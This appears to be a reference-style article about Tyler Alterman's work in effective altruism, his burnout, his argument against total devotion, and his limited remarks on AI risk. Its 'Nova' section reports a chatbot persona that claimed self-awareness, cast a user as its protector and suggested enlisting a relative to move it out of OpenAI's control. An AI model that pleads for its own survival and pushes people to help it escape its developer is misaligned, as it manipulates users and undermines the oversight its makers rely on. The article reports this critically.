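# Tyler Alterman on AI risk, total devotion and living well

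## Who Tyler Alterman is and what he has said about AI

Tyler Alterman is a writer and organiser who helped to build the effective altruism movement in the 2010s and has since written about how that work affected him. He came to it from cognitive science and graphic design, and AI was never his field. His writing bears on AI risk because his best-known essay warns against living for a single purpose, and some of the people he writes for live only to prevent an AI catastrophe.

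### Effective altruism and the worry about AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to help others most with their money and time. Malaria nets cost a few dollars each, for example, and spending around $5,000 on them prevents one death on average. An effective altruist asks whether the same money would do more good elsewhere, and gives accordingly. In *Communities of belief vs. communities of chemistry*, Alterman described the core idea to the podcaster Spencer Greenberg (2024) as doing good better using reason and evidence. He called it a very lightweight philosophy and said he still holds it.

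The same arithmetic, applied to future generations, leads to concern about AI. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. If people not yet born count as much as people alive now, and there could be vastly more of them, then even slightly reducing the chance of extinction may be worth more than anything a health charity can do. Many effective altruists think the largest such risk comes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and from the superintelligence that could follow. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* outlines the usual story, in which engineers at some point build a system smarter than the smartest humans, and great upheaval follows as such systems far surpass their makers.

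Timelines are estimates of when AGI will arrive. Someone with short timelines expects it within a few years, and may conclude that they can put off friendships, children and hobbies until the danger is over.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that most experts in academia and industry saw no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to the whole species. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks part of this disagreement is about the wrong thing. Many people dismiss the danger altogether because they find it implausible that an AI would escape human control, but Nielsen sees the danger in the raw power that superintelligence would give whoever has it and in how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to build. The argument has meanwhile reached a wide audience. When Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and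 warned of a reckless race toward superintelligence, his post passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Alterman's years in the movement came well before that.

### From EA Global to FractalU

In 2013 Alterman was looking online for advice on how to make a difference when he came across the philosopher Peter Singer. He soon moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, which had the highest concentration of effective altruists. With various co-founders, he started several of the movement's early projects, including its conference, EA Global, which grew out of a smaller summit run by a group called Leverage Research; EA Ventures, the forerunner of the grantmaker EA Funds; and the Pareto Fellowship, which brought in new people. He also helped launch reducetarianism, a campaign to get people to eat less meat, and served as director of growth at the US branch of the Centre for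 Effective Altruism. He later co-founded a start-up, Reserve, to earn money to give away.

He was around people who worried about AI throughout. His team planned the first EA Global from an office of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations concerned with AI risk, and its neighbour the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning techniques. He then burned out and did very little work from 2018 to 2021.

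Since then his projects have been smaller and more local. FractalU, which describes itself as "an improvised college in NYC", offers cheap in-person classes, often in living rooms and offices lent by supporters. It lists Alterman as one of six founders, and he has co-taught a course there on "identity play", which means deliberately using alter egos to get around one's inhibitions. By 2024 he was also writing a novel. He told Greenberg that he no longer identified with the EA movement, though he still counted dozens of effective altruists as friends.

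### The writings, and how much of each is about AI

The main text is the essay *Effective altruism in the garden of ends*, which Alterman posted on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, in 2022 as an entry in a contest for criticism of EA. The essay is long, but only a few sentences concern AI. He imagines one catastrophe, notes that the two friends who gave him the ideal of "Terminator-like focus" both worked on AI safety, quotes a line from the rationality teacher Anna Salamon about truth-seeking and existential risk, and concedes in a footnote that readers with short AI timelines might not accept his argument. The rest is about devotion in general, and Alterman says he has Buddhists, Christians and climate activists in mind as well as effective altruists.

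Alterman, posting as tyleralterman, answers objections in the long comment thread under the essay. In one reply, he gives his opinion at the time on how soon AGI would arrive. His other replies are about desire, obligation, illness and whether the sacrifices that EA seems to demand are real. His forum profile shows only 60 comments, and those at the top are mostly from this thread.

The interview with Greenberg appeared on 26 September 2024. Most of it is about friendship, parties and alter egos, and they discuss EA only in the last part. Alterman explains there why, in his most driven years, he sprinted up a hill every morning to save time on exercise. He believed that a friendly superintelligence was possible, that it could cure diseases and solve food crises, and that any delay in creating it would therefore lead to deaths on an enormous scale. He summed up the mindset as "Minutes wasted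 could mean millions of lives lost". He added that he supposed he still believed in the possibility, "just in a different way", without saying how it differed.

In this belief, AI is a rescuer, which is in tension with the catastrophe in the essay. If a friendly superintelligence would save millions, people die while it is delayed, but rushing could produce a careless one that destroys everything. Alterman never compares the two beliefs or says which matters more to him. Someone trying to live by either would have no time off. AI was also not his only worry in those years. When Greenberg asked how real the stakes had felt, Alterman gave the example of a pandemic caused by synthetic biology, which he used to picture killing everyone he loved.

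The last item, a 2025 post about a chatbot, is the only one of the four about AI, and it does not discuss extinction. Other people have quoted some of Alterman's follow-up posts on X, which are also about chatbots and whether they could be conscious. He does not give a probability of catastrophe, judge an AI company's safety work, or take a side on pausing or regulating AI in any of this material. He has posted on X for years and may have said more there, but the readable record on AI doom is too thin to attribute a worked-out position to him.

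### An earth with nobody on it

Near the start of the essay, Alterman describes the catastrophe in a passage that follows sunlight around the world. It falls on his partner, half asleep in Berlin, his parents in New York, who hope for grandchildren, lonely friends in California, and a boy in Kenya whose stomach hurts from hookworms. Then it reaches the windows of cities thirty years in the future. Few people there know that there may be no one left the next day, because someone at Google, OpenAI or Tsinghua University has started a process whose goal is to maximise economic output. The process runs out of control and uses the atoms of friends, children, dogs, trees and pavements as raw material, "unless we hit stop".

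This is a short version of a thought experiment that people in AI safety usually tell about paperclips. A system very competently pursues a single goal that doesn't include human beings, so they are useful to it only for the matter they are made of, even though it bears them no malice. Alterman replaces the paperclips with something that companies and governments really do try to maximise, which makes the scenario more realistic.

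The passage shows that he takes the risk of extinction seriously enough to put it on a short list of things that matter, alongside the partner's cheek, the parents, the boy in Kenya and the people of the future. He calls all of these "quest relevant", a phrase borrowed from role-playing games, and extinction doesn't displace the others. He doesn't argue that extinction will happen, and the passage shouldn't be read as a forecast, although the thirty years suggest that in 2022 he thought the danger was some way off.

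### Nova

Alterman opens the 2025 post by saying that "cognitive security" is as important as basic literacy, then tells a story about a relative he calls Bob.

Bob had started chatting with ChatGPT seven days earlier. Its replies settled into the voice of "Nova", supposedly a self-aware AI that needed Bob's help to keep existing. Bob introduced a few friends to the thread and asked them to be sceptical, but the replies stayed in character. In the messages, Bob was Nova's "protector" and his friendship kept it alive. After Bob mentioned Alterman, who had worked in crypto and knew people in technology, the messages included a suggestion that Alterman could help move Nova out of OpenAI's control, along with talking points for the call.

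Bob put Alterman on speakerphone with the voice version of ChatGPT. At first it defended Nova's sentience. Then Alterman noticed that he kept calling it Nova, and that this brought on the persona. A language model continues the conversation it is given, so repeated mentions of Nova tend to produce more of the persona. When he asked for an answer out of character, ChatGPT explained in its neutral register that it had generated a persona to suit what Bob seemed to want. Bob was upset that Alterman might be destroying Nova, and his distress brought back the Nova voice, which now took his side. Alterman then steered the thread through several characters, including a dim-witted one whom he asked to explain how it had deceived Bob. Watching one thread become a series of different people finally changed Bob's mind, and he wrote afterwards that he was embarrassed to have fallen for it.

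Alterman insists that Bob is no fool, noting that he has a background in robotics and runs investigations for a living. Research on related cases gives this some support. *From chatbots to astral intelligences* (Treasure, 2025) describes people with spiritual beliefs about AI who show no sign of the paranoia or delusions that clinicians associate with psychosis, although the press often calls such cases "AI psychosis".

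Alterman, who says he uses AI many times a day, ends the post by calling for action against threads like Nova, which he compares to tapeworms that feed on money, attention and talent. He wants people to find them as disgusting as rats and roaches, and to distrust by default anyone online they have not met in person or on a video call. He also proposes courses and a browser tool that would warn users when they are probably dealing with a "parasite".

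Some readers doubted the story. One wrote that parts of it gave a sense that "this might have been embellished", like viral Reddit posts, and asked whether anybody knew of another case in which a persona had got a user to recruit relatives. Alterman replied to such questions that it had really happened. Only he has vouched for the details, and Bob is anonymous. There is more evidence for the phenomenon itself. The AI researcher Joscha Bach said that three people had come to him with the same experience, and a reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, which covered the story, reported bringing out the Nova persona in GPT-4o within a few prompts. The name may have an ordinary explanation, since "Nova" is also one of OpenAI's stock synthetic voices.

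A better objection is that Alterman repeats Bob's error in how he tells the story. He writes that Nova baits, asks, defends itself and at last "admits" that it is not self-aware. Another reader of Zvi blamed ordinary grammar, which makes the subject of any verb sound like an agent, and retold the episode without one. In that version, the text set off pareidolia in Bob, the habit of seeing a face in a cloud, and each of his replies reinforced the pattern. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected to the word "admitted" for the same reason, and called the post an attempt at a "memetic antidote, but not a truth-aligned one".

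The objection also applies to the demonstration on the phone. Switching personas showed Bob that Nova depended on what people typed. It could not rule out that something in the system was conscious, because the neutral voice that denied being sentient was another persona, also prompted by Alterman. He later accepted this, writing on X that "I actually have no way of telling whether Nova was self-aware" and that it had been wrong to treat the claim of sentience as the deceit. He still thought it worth showing Bob how readily these systems reverse their claims.

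The disgust can be judged without settling what Nova was. A reader of Zvi suggested asking whether an AI is a parasite or a symbiote, whether or not it is sentient, and warned that teaching people to loathe AIs would be close to xenophobia if AIs ever became the equals of humans. Alterman, who says he is sympathetic to the idea that digital agents could become conscious, came to a similar view. After the pseudonymous AI writer Janus objected that he was treating "sentient" and "parasitic" as opposites, he agreed that a sentient AI could be a parasite and that an insentient one could be a good companion.

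## Why he thinks total devotion does harm

Alterman argues against total devotion mainly by describing what it did to him. His 2022 essay tells the story as a series of steps, each of which seemed reasonable given the one before. It starts with a calculation about the price of a child's life and ends with several years when he could hardly get out of bed.

### The price of a film

The sum came from an article that proposed dead children as a unit of currency. Its author estimated that charity could save a child for roughly $800, so someone who spent $800 on a laptop had in effect let a child die for it. Alterman looked for a way around this argument and couldn't find one. He had little money but plenty of time, and he was good at networking, so he thought he could raise $800 in a couple of hours, about the length of a film. He concluded that each time he watched a film he was letting a child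 die, and that this made him a murderer.

By this reasoning, Alterman would have had to keep working even if saving a life cost more. At around $5,000 a life, spending two hours fundraising instead of watching a film would save about a sixth of a life, and a fourteen-hour day of fundraising would still save one. The calculation has no stopping point, because there is always another hour to work and another child to save. It also assumes that the fourteenth hour of work raises as much as the first, and that working fourteen hours today has no effect on what he can do next year. Alterman later decided that this last assumption was badly wrong.

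He began working 12 to 14 hours a day, weekends included. He told Greenberg in 2024 that he did jumping jacks as soon as the alarm went off, sprinted up his hill, ate a meal optimised for health, and then worked in timed 25-minute blocks until night, with breaks to jog in place or talk to a colleague. He looked for people to do parts of this with him.

To live up to the "Terminator-like focus" that his two friends in AI safety had suggested, Alterman stopped making art, reasoning that it was not worth a child's life. He gave up girlfriends, old friends, live music, phone calls to his mother and his lifelong hope of becoming a father. He stopped wearing the bright outfits he was known for, in case they made the movement look less respectable. He also learned hundreds of rationality techniques, until he used them for nearly all his thinking.

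He also treated other people differently. He cultivated contacts for their money, talent or prestige, and although he had a rule against lying, he sometimes misled people when he thought it might serve the greater good. He looked down on effective altruists who still played video games or cooked elaborate dinners. He even wrote to request a sequel to the article about dead children, this time about wasted time. Its author declined, replying that "nobody can do 100% effective things all the time without going crazy". Alterman was 24 at the time, and says a wise person would have listened.

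He says that for a while the regime made him good at his job as director of growth, which helps explain why he trusted it for so long.

### Rest that stopped working

After a couple of years he began to lose energy. He had taken Elon Musk as one of his models, and a friend of Musk's told him that even Musk made time for fun. He also read that many great figures of history had had hobbies and romances. He decided that he had merely been neglecting maintenance, so he returned to films, poems, old friends and his mother as things a human body needs to keep working.

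He soon felt worse than when he had gone without them. When he watched films, he had the thought "Refresh me faster!" in the back of his head. He went to bars if allies would be there. He found a girlfriend in the movement, and they spent their evenings planning for the long-term future. While dancing to drums by a lake in Oakland, he wondered how to dance usefully and thought of acting out important ideas to absorb them. He told Greenberg that he had to learn some principle of strategy when he played the card game Magic: The Gathering, and that he sometimes made the sound of a video-game character's health bar refilling in his head.

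Alterman calls this attitude instrumentalism, by which he means treating something, including oneself, only as a tool for something else. He thinks it fails because it distracts people from what they are doing. Someone who dances in order to recover keeps checking whether the dancing has worked, and so never gets absorbed enough for it to work. Similarly, trying hard to sleep keeps people awake. If he is right, the usual advice to rest so that you can work better will fail for the people who take it most literally.

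Alterman refers readers to John Stuart Mill's autobiography for an earlier account of such a collapse. Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian philosopher, had made reforming the world his goal in life. He enjoyed other things along the way but rested his whole happiness on that goal. After several years he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about at once, and answered no. Mill's goal had lost its charm, whereas Alterman tried to give up on helping the world and found that he still wanted to.

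### When recovery became frightening

Eventually Alterman lost the will to live. He felt obliged to stay alive to carry out his duties, but he could not do them, and getting up took hours. By then he had cut himself off from most of the people who could have helped. He had been out of touch with his old friends for years, and his new friends were all colleagues. By the reasoning about films, taking up their time would mean more deaths. He did not tell his parents, who liked to see him happy. He left his start-up, Reserve, mostly by not showing up.

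He also had ties to Leverage Research, which was full of people as driven as he was. He rented a cheap room with part of his salary from Paradigm, a Leverage affiliate that had incubated Reserve. The essay originally said that Leverage had rented the room for him, which Alterman has since corrected. He tried a few of Leverage's experimental therapies and thought well of the techniques, many of which he still uses. But the people who ran the therapies wanted to remove psychological blocks to working on the world's biggest problems. Successful therapy would send him back to the life that had made him ill, and he had "begun to associate the prospect of recovery with personal obliteration".

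He felt the same about everything else he tried, including antidepressants, exercise, meditation and ordinary therapy, because "they had a chance of actually working". This is the most unusual part of his account, since most people with depression want to get better and can't, while he also had a reason not to want to. That would explain why he stayed ill for about three years despite trying nearly every standard remedy. But he may equally have arrived at this explanation while depressed, to make sense of remedies that weren't working, and we can't tell which from his memory of the time. He came to blame the whole sequence on an underlying belief that some authority outside him obliged him to help.

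### The charge against effective altruism

Alterman bases a criticism of the movement on his own experience. As far as he can tell, many "hardcore" EAs, his term for people who reorganise their whole lives around doing the most good, go through a "dark night", a long depression like his. He adds that such people often end up in the movement's most critical jobs. He grants that EA has support groups and has discussed burnout at length, but he doubts that therapy and coaching are enough for people who believe it is wrong to rest. A therapist can teach them to relax, but that will do little good if they still believe people will die if they relax. He thinks they have to examine that belief.

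He also thinks the movement has reason to care about the harm total devotion does, even if it values only results. He told Greenberg that when a person with influence collapses, everyone who depended on them may be left worse off than before.

It is less clear how the movement does the damage, since Alterman could not recall anyone in it telling him to stop watching films. He did recall Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing that people might need things like a trip to the cinema to feel inspired for their work. Alterman thinks this advice is also poisonous, because it makes the trip a means to the work. He puts more of the blame on unspoken norms and on the phrase "trying to save the world", which was common in his circles. One reader of the essay recalled examples from her time in EA, when people asked her why anyone would study anthropology purely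 out of interest and recommended self-care because it makes you productive afterwards.

Such norms are hard to resist for someone who believes there is an emergency. Alterman asked Greenberg to imagine telling a film-loving aid worker in a war zone to take a few days off every week to watch films. The aid worker, he said, would swear at you. "I was essentially in crisis mode every single day," Alterman said of himself. His crisis had no end date, whereas an aid worker, as Greenberg pointed out, would see theirs as temporary.

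He thinks people in this state can barely hear outside criticism. He told Greenberg that they struggle to entertain any idea from outside the ideology, so he would begin by arguing within it. On the EA Forum in 2022, he wrote that it was "really hard to critique EA in a way that EAs will find convincing". He asked which criticisms had ever changed the movement, and whether they had needed a prestigious champion. This may be why he addresses the essay partly to consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and tells them that the dark night is bad for results too.

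### Other explanations for the collapse

The strongest evidence against Alterman's criticism of EA culture is his own account. He told Greenberg that he goes to extremes with whatever he takes up. When he was a graphic designer, he designed all day and searched the city's signs for ideas. He thought philosophy had driven him more than social pressure had, and that the people around him, if anything, had urged moderation because they could see he was going too hard. It is hard to blame a culture for a collapse that its members tried to prevent. This evidence does not undermine his weaker claim that EA attracts people of this kind. If it does attract them, EA should expect to have many of them and look out for them, even if it did not make them that way.

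He also did not see the philosophical mistake at the time. In the interview he said his body rebelled first, and he began to disagree with the movement intellectually only after he had started to recover. The essay's diagnosis was therefore made in hindsight. It could still be right, but someone whose depression had another cause might well have looked for a mistake afterwards and found the same one.

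One commenter on the essay suggested that a mysterious gut condition, which the essay leaves out, may have contributed to Alterman's suffering. He replied that his burnout and disabling depression began about nine months before the gut symptoms, and that according to his doctors a period of severe stress often sets off symptoms like his. He accepted that the illness then made things much worse. His best guess was a loop in which maximising caused stress, stress upset his gut, and the gut trouble caused more suffering. The order of events counts against the illness as the original cause, but it does not show how much of his suffering over the following three years was due to devotion and how much to the illness. The essay would be more persuasive if it had mentioned the illness.

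His reason for setting therapists aside is also weak. He stopped seeing his because they treated his pursuit of effective altruism as a pathology, which was understandable given what the pursuit was doing to him. But therapists can fail such patients in another way, as Greenberg explained in 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling large global problems. Patients in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) often list the evidence for and against a worry. Greenberg thinks this is unhelpful for someone who has already studied the evidence on existential risk and still finds it frightening.

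Some evidence suggests that therapy helps effective altruists when the provider knows the community. Rethink Wellbeing says participants in its group CBT for effective altruists reported a drop of about 20 to 30% in symptoms of depression and anxiety. These are the provider's own figures, and people who sign up for help at a low point often improve anyway. The participants were also a general group of members, which may not have included many people as badly off as Alterman was. In the same announcement, Rethink Wellbeing advertises a gain equivalent to about eight extra working hours a week, which is a harmless selling point for most people but would have been a reason for Alterman to stay away in 2018.

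Other members did not recognise the movement he described. One, aged 42, had pledged 10% of his income and never thought he should give more, because he had read early on that excessive sacrifice would put newcomers off and make him less able to help. Yet he also wrote that he was earning the minimum wage, had a newborn baby, and was eating a lot of ramen to keep the pledge. Many other commenters said they had been through something like Alterman's dark night, or had lost friends to it. A thread under an essay about burnout will attract such people, so their number is weak evidence about the movement as a whole.

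### What surveys of the field have found

Greenberg's team ran the most relevant survey, of people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. He discussed it with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in the same podcast. Each question got between 60 and 110 answers, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Rodriguez (2026) gives the sample as about 80. Most respondents were between 25 and 45, and most had worked in their field for less than ten years.

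The median respondent chose six psychological difficulties from a list. The most common was trouble switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer reported loneliness (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%) and fear of death (22%). Just over half said that such problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

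Some of this resembles Alterman's account. One respondent wrote that because the need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough", which is the same reasoning as the $800 sum, applied to work instead of money. Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. They described patients in a chronic, low-grade state of emergency who sprint and then crash. But therapists see the people who are struggling, and some respondents said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem. A couple complained that the survey had no option for work that had improved their mental health.

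The way respondents were recruited makes the percentages hard to interpret. Clearer Thinking, Greenberg's organisation, posted an open call on the EA Forum for what appears to be this survey. The post invited current and former workers to answer anonymously and gave the subject as the psychological challenges of high-impact work. People with such challenges had more reason to respond, but people in Alterman's state would have been less likely to, since he was not answering messages from friends. The first bias would raise the figures and the second would lower them, so nobody can say whether they are too high or too low. Even with a random sample of 80, the 59% for burnout could be off by about eleven points either way. Respondents may also have meant anything by "burnout" from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function.

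*2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel lonely or disconnected* reports a smaller survey that covers AI safety alone. It draws on interviews with 35 people in Australia and New Zealand and a questionnaire based on them, which 37 people answered. The author says he is not a trained social scientist. Twenty of the 37 did not yet work in AI safety but hoped to. Of the 36 who answered the question on loneliness, 26 felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes while pursuing such a career, and 83% at least sometimes had feelings such as self-doubt or fear of failure. Respondents rated a lack of well-paid local jobs and a lack of mentors as the biggest obstacles. Overwork on Alterman's scale can hardly be the main trouble for people who are still trying to get into the field.

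Broader surveys of effective altruists are, if anything, mildly encouraging. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* describes a positive pattern overall, although some people said EA had made their mental health worse. A 2019 survey of 303 effective altruists found slightly better mental health among the more involved, but the difference was not statistically significant, and *EA mental health survey results and analysis* cautions against taking its estimates at face value. Neither result rules out Alterman's claim, because he is talking about a small and extreme group whose troubles an average could easily hide, and people who have broken down and left the movement are unlikely to fill in its surveys.

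The two surveys of people working on these risks can't show how common breakdowns like his are. They also can't show what causes them, because people were questioned only once and there was no comparison group. To find out, researchers would need to follow newcomers for several years, record how far each one rearranged their life around AI safety, and compare them with people in other demanding jobs. For now, the nearest comparison is with young academics, who also work long hours on short contracts. When the journal Nature surveyed 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of mental health concerns related to their work, slightly more than the 45% in Greenberg's survey who had thought of leaving or cutting back. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the strain in AI safety could come from insecure, competitive work rather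 than from feeling responsible for saving the world.

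## His alternative: helping as one aim among several

Alterman began to recover when he asked where his duty to help came from. Without noticing, he had been using "obligation" to mean something he would be a bad person for not doing. By his calculation about films, he was nearly always failing to meet that obligation.

### Who was holding the whip

To find the source of the duty, he imagined giving it up. He pictured himself as a management consultant with sunglasses and a Ferrari who gave nothing to charity, and asked who or what would punish him or make him go back. He doubted that a god would, and no law of physics would either. Most of his friends and family would be pleased to see more of him, and he might even gain status. He was unsure about a perfectly rational being, because reason helps people pursue their aims, but he was asking where those aims come from.

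He then reconsidered Singer's best-known thought experiment. Singer asks students whether they would be obliged to wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, at the cost of muddy clothes and a missed class, and they all say yes. Alterman instead asked himself whether he would still want to save the child if the universe had declared him good whatever he did. He decided he would, and 96% of the 697 people who answered a similarly worded poll he ran on Twitter said they would too. He warns of sampling bias and imperfect wording. Two years later he told Greenberg that the figure was something like 98%.

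He concluded that obligation was a whip he had been using on himself to make himself do what he already wanted to do. He started translating moral language, so that "One is obliged to help" meant either that someone wanted him to help or that he wanted to. He was afraid he would stop helping without the whip, but he was sure he would burn out again if he kept using it. Helping became one desire among others, such as listening to music, seeing friends outside the movement, or carrying a stranger's pram down the subway stairs. He quotes a philosopher friend, Jesper Östman, who says that morality is relevant to us only because we care about it, and that we care about other things too.

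The poll supports less of this than it seems to. Almost 700 people answered, so random error is small, but Alterman's followers are not a random sample, and it is easy to say that one would save a child. The desire to help is also strongest in a case like the pond, where the child is in plain view and the rescue takes minutes. Alterman's sense of duty had kept him working into the fourteenth hour of the day for people he would never meet. People feel they need an "ought" in situations like that, when they no longer want to help. The poll would have been more informative if it had asked whether people would still want to give a tenth of their income to strangers abroad. Wanting to do something also doesn't show that there is no duty to do it. Most parents, for example, want to feed their children and also have a duty to.

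The search for a source depends on rejecting objective moral truth. A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, would say that Alterman was looking for the wrong thing when he asked who would punish him, because a claim can be true without anyone enforcing it. People who think 91 is a prime number are wrong even though nobody punishes them. Alterman considered whether morality might be part of the fabric of the universe, but he told Greenberg only that he didn't see much evidence for it.

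Greenberg and Ace, who cite Alterman's burnout as an example of the harm people do by denying their other values, accept this limit. They grant that someone who believes in objective moral truth can value many things and still feel bound to put some of them first. They are criticising people who reject such truth yet say they should only maximise happiness. This may describe much of the movement, since more than half of the effective altruists who answered a Twitter poll in Greenberg and Ace's post said they were not moral realists. One commenter objected even to this narrower criticism, pointing out that some philosophers think "oughts" can be real even if they consist only of our own attitudes. If so, Alterman could have discovered that the demands he felt came from himself and still have had a reason to meet them.

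Alterman changed his mind only about how much to devote to doing good, not about effective altruism as a method. The researcher Ajeya Cotra drew this distinction on another episode of Clearer Thinking, separating the personal decision of how much to devote from the question of how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Posting on the forum as tyleralterman, Alterman wrote that many of the movement's cultural tendencies keep it from carrying out its own philosophy well enough.

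### Dancing for its own sake

Films and bars had failed to revive Alterman because he was focused on being revived. He compares this to reading a favourite book only to get an A+ on a test.

His best example of getting absorbed in something comes from planning the first EA Global. His team held dance breaks between blocks of processing applications and emailing speakers, and the breaks gave them energy for the rest of the day. He thinks they worked because the team turned the office into a rave and danced wholeheartedly, and that dancing only to feel alive enough to get back to the emails would not have nourished him. He has nothing against useful results, and says he does his best work when he does it for its own sake. He also recommends looking for something to enjoy in washing up or using Microsoft Excel.

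The dance breaks also show that people can fully enjoy a useful activity, as long as they forget its purpose while doing it. This claim is more modest than the claim that treating an end as a means spoils it, and it is easier to believe, since plenty of people take up football to lose weight and come to love it.

Alterman recommends the fifth chapter of Mill's *Autobiography* to consequentialists in a dark night, because it describes a recovery as well as a collapse. Mill found that sunshine, books, conversation and public affairs could again give him some pleasure, "not intense, but sufficient for cheerfulness". He had several relapses, some lasting months, but was never as miserable again. He did not give up reform or analysis, but he decided that he had neglected his feelings, which also needed exercise, and that he should keep his faculties in balance.

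This is close to Alterman's conclusion, but Mill's account supports him less well on the question of means. Mill writes that he was drawn to whatever seemed "instrumental" to cultivating his feelings, so he came to poetry and art at least partly as a treatment. He says he eventually learned their value from experience.

People often ask Alterman how anyone could balance so many aims. He told Greenberg that we already balance eating, peeing, keeping cool and staying entertained every day without a spreadsheet. But hunger goes away after a meal, whereas about as many people are in need after a day's work as before it. An aim that is never satisfied will keep crowding out the others unless something limits it. Alterman's desire to help is limited by how empty, irritable and foggy he becomes when he neglects his other aims.

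### Fractal altruism

Alterman doesn't think people can manage this balance alone. Someone alone in the wilderness has to choose between building a shelter and looking for food before dark. In a tribe, the forager feeds the builder, and the builder's shelter lets the forager sleep well. He thinks modern idealists are like the person alone. Helping the world seems to require giving up love and art because they have not built a community that supports all three.

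He calls his proposal fractal altruism because members would apply the same principles of effectiveness and altruism to themselves, their neighbours and the world. He imagines a community like New York's Chinatown, and rules out communes because they don't last. Friends and relatives would gradually move to the same part of a city, perhaps to share childcare or to work at a new university. Some of them would be devoted to large causes, but this wouldn't be required of everyone.

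He expects trade-offs to shrink but not disappear. Effort spent on a tango class could have gone into a conference for alternative-meat entrepreneurs, but people attending the conference might become new dance partners, and the class might help them get to know each other. Grandparents who run a daycare take little away from the larger causes if they couldn't have helped with AI policy.

The analogy with the tribe is weakest where Alterman most needs it, because neighbours can build your shelter but can't fall in love or dance for you. They can free up time by looking after children, which helps parents a great deal, but someone who believes that every hour belongs to the cause will give it those hours too. Fractal altruism therefore can't replace the argument about obligation, because it works only for people who already accept some version of that argument. Alterman says he is still figuring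 this part out. He points to friends' shared-living projects in San Francisco and New York, but has no evidence that people who live in them burn out less.

In the podcast he said that a movement like EA doesn't easily turn into such a neighbourhood because it is what he calls a community of belief, united by something its members can state in a sentence. These communities form quickly, and as an effective altruist he could once find a couch to sleep on in almost any developed country. But he would have felt awkward telling his host about problems with his girlfriend, and he joked that a fellow member might not help you move house because they would think they had more important things to do.

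A community of chemistry consists of people who like being around each other. Alterman spent about a year bringing his friends together to build his own before they began to form friendships that didn't depend on him. He compares a shared belief to a single rope that takes all the strain, and friendship to many ropes. Many of his connections from a club for typography enthusiasts faded after he gave up graphic design.

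Greenberg objected that liking two people doesn't mean they will like each other, and Alterman agreed that this limits how far such communities can spread. He also said that people who join a local church for its beliefs often form real friendships. One commenter on the essay had found the same in EA, where shared principles had led people to share houses and to eat and play music together. So it may be enough for a devoted person to have some friends, inside or outside the movement, who would stay if that person changed their mind.

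### Whose joys count

A commenter called Brad told Alterman that he had been "essentially correct" during his dark night. Brad thinks a person's own joys matter, but no more than anyone else's, and that one's time and money can usually do more for other people. He accepts rest and pleasure as ways to keep going, which he calls feeding the beast, but he thinks treating them as separate ends gives one's own experiences extra weight for no good reason.

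tyleralterman replied that his other aims were no more beastly than his wish to help, since they all came from the same set of values. This explains why he doesn't look down on them, but where a desire comes from doesn't settle how much it should count. He then asked whether Brad was a moral realist. Brad said yes, and Alterman did not continue the exchange. Against a realist who believes in impartiality, he can still argue that total devotion breaks people, but Brad had already granted that.

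Another commenter, Braxton, had the opposite worry, that if morality matters only because we care about it, people who don't care seem to have no duties at all. Alterman promised a full reply, but his provisional one does not address this. On his view, he can tell the man in the Ferrari that he wishes the man would help, but not that the man is doing anything wrong. Some people who reject moral realism accept this, but it is hard to accept for people who joined the movement because they thought it was wrong to ignore distant deaths.

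### A hundredfold difference

Braxton also quoted an objection that doesn't depend on duty. In *My bargain with the EA machine*, Neyman (2022) drew his possible careers as an ellipse, with impact on one axis and how good each career was by his own values on the other. He wanted one that did well on both, even if another would do more for the world. A commenter, ThomasW, thought the ellipse understated how much impact Neyman might give up. In a similar ellipse that ThomasW drew, enjoyable work had about 30% less impact than gruelling work. But impact may well follow a power law, in which a few options account for most of the total, as with citations and donations. When ThomasW redrew the graph on that assumption, enjoyable work had a hundredth of the impact of gruelling work.

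Fun and friendship don't seem to vary much from one decent life to another, so someone choosing between careers must either let impact decide or give their own enjoyment an enormous weight. Neyman replied that he gave his enjoyment that weight in practice and wasn't sure he could endorse doing so. A person can hold many values, as Alterman does, and still face this problem.

Alterman's reply to Braxton doesn't address this argument, but others had already answered parts of it under Neyman's post. The factor of a hundred comes from rescaling an axis, not from data on careers. People also can't tell in advance which option will be exceptional, so expected impact varies less than actual impact. One commenter added that doubling your hours on AI alignment theory would not make progress a hundred times more likely.

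This last reply helps Alterman most. At his most driven he worked up to 98 hours a week, about two and a half times a normal 40-hour week. The power law is mainly a reason to choose carefully what to work on, perhaps even to take a less enjoyable job. It gives little reason to give up films or phone calls to one's mother, though fields where a small edge decides who makes the breakthrough may be exceptions. The objection is stronger against large choices, such as writing a novel instead of working on a global problem.

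### Is it a trick?

Alterman quotes with approval Salamon's line about truth-seeking: "Rationality for rationality's sake…for x-risk's sake". She had argued that people who seek the truth only in order to reduce existential risk will cut corners when they are in a hurry. One commenter thought this had "the flavour of a trick", because people who pursue something for its own sake in order to be more useful are still aiming at usefulness. The commenter thought that real freedom requires accepting that you might do less good.

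Philosophers have long debated a similar problem. *The Alienation Objection* sets out the complaint that utilitarians have "one thought too many" when they think about people they love in terms of the greater good. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, answered that a "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to leading the life that does the most good but need not think in those terms from day to day. Cocking and Oakley (1995) replied that the commitment itself is the problem, because it still governs the person's friendships even if it never comes to mind.

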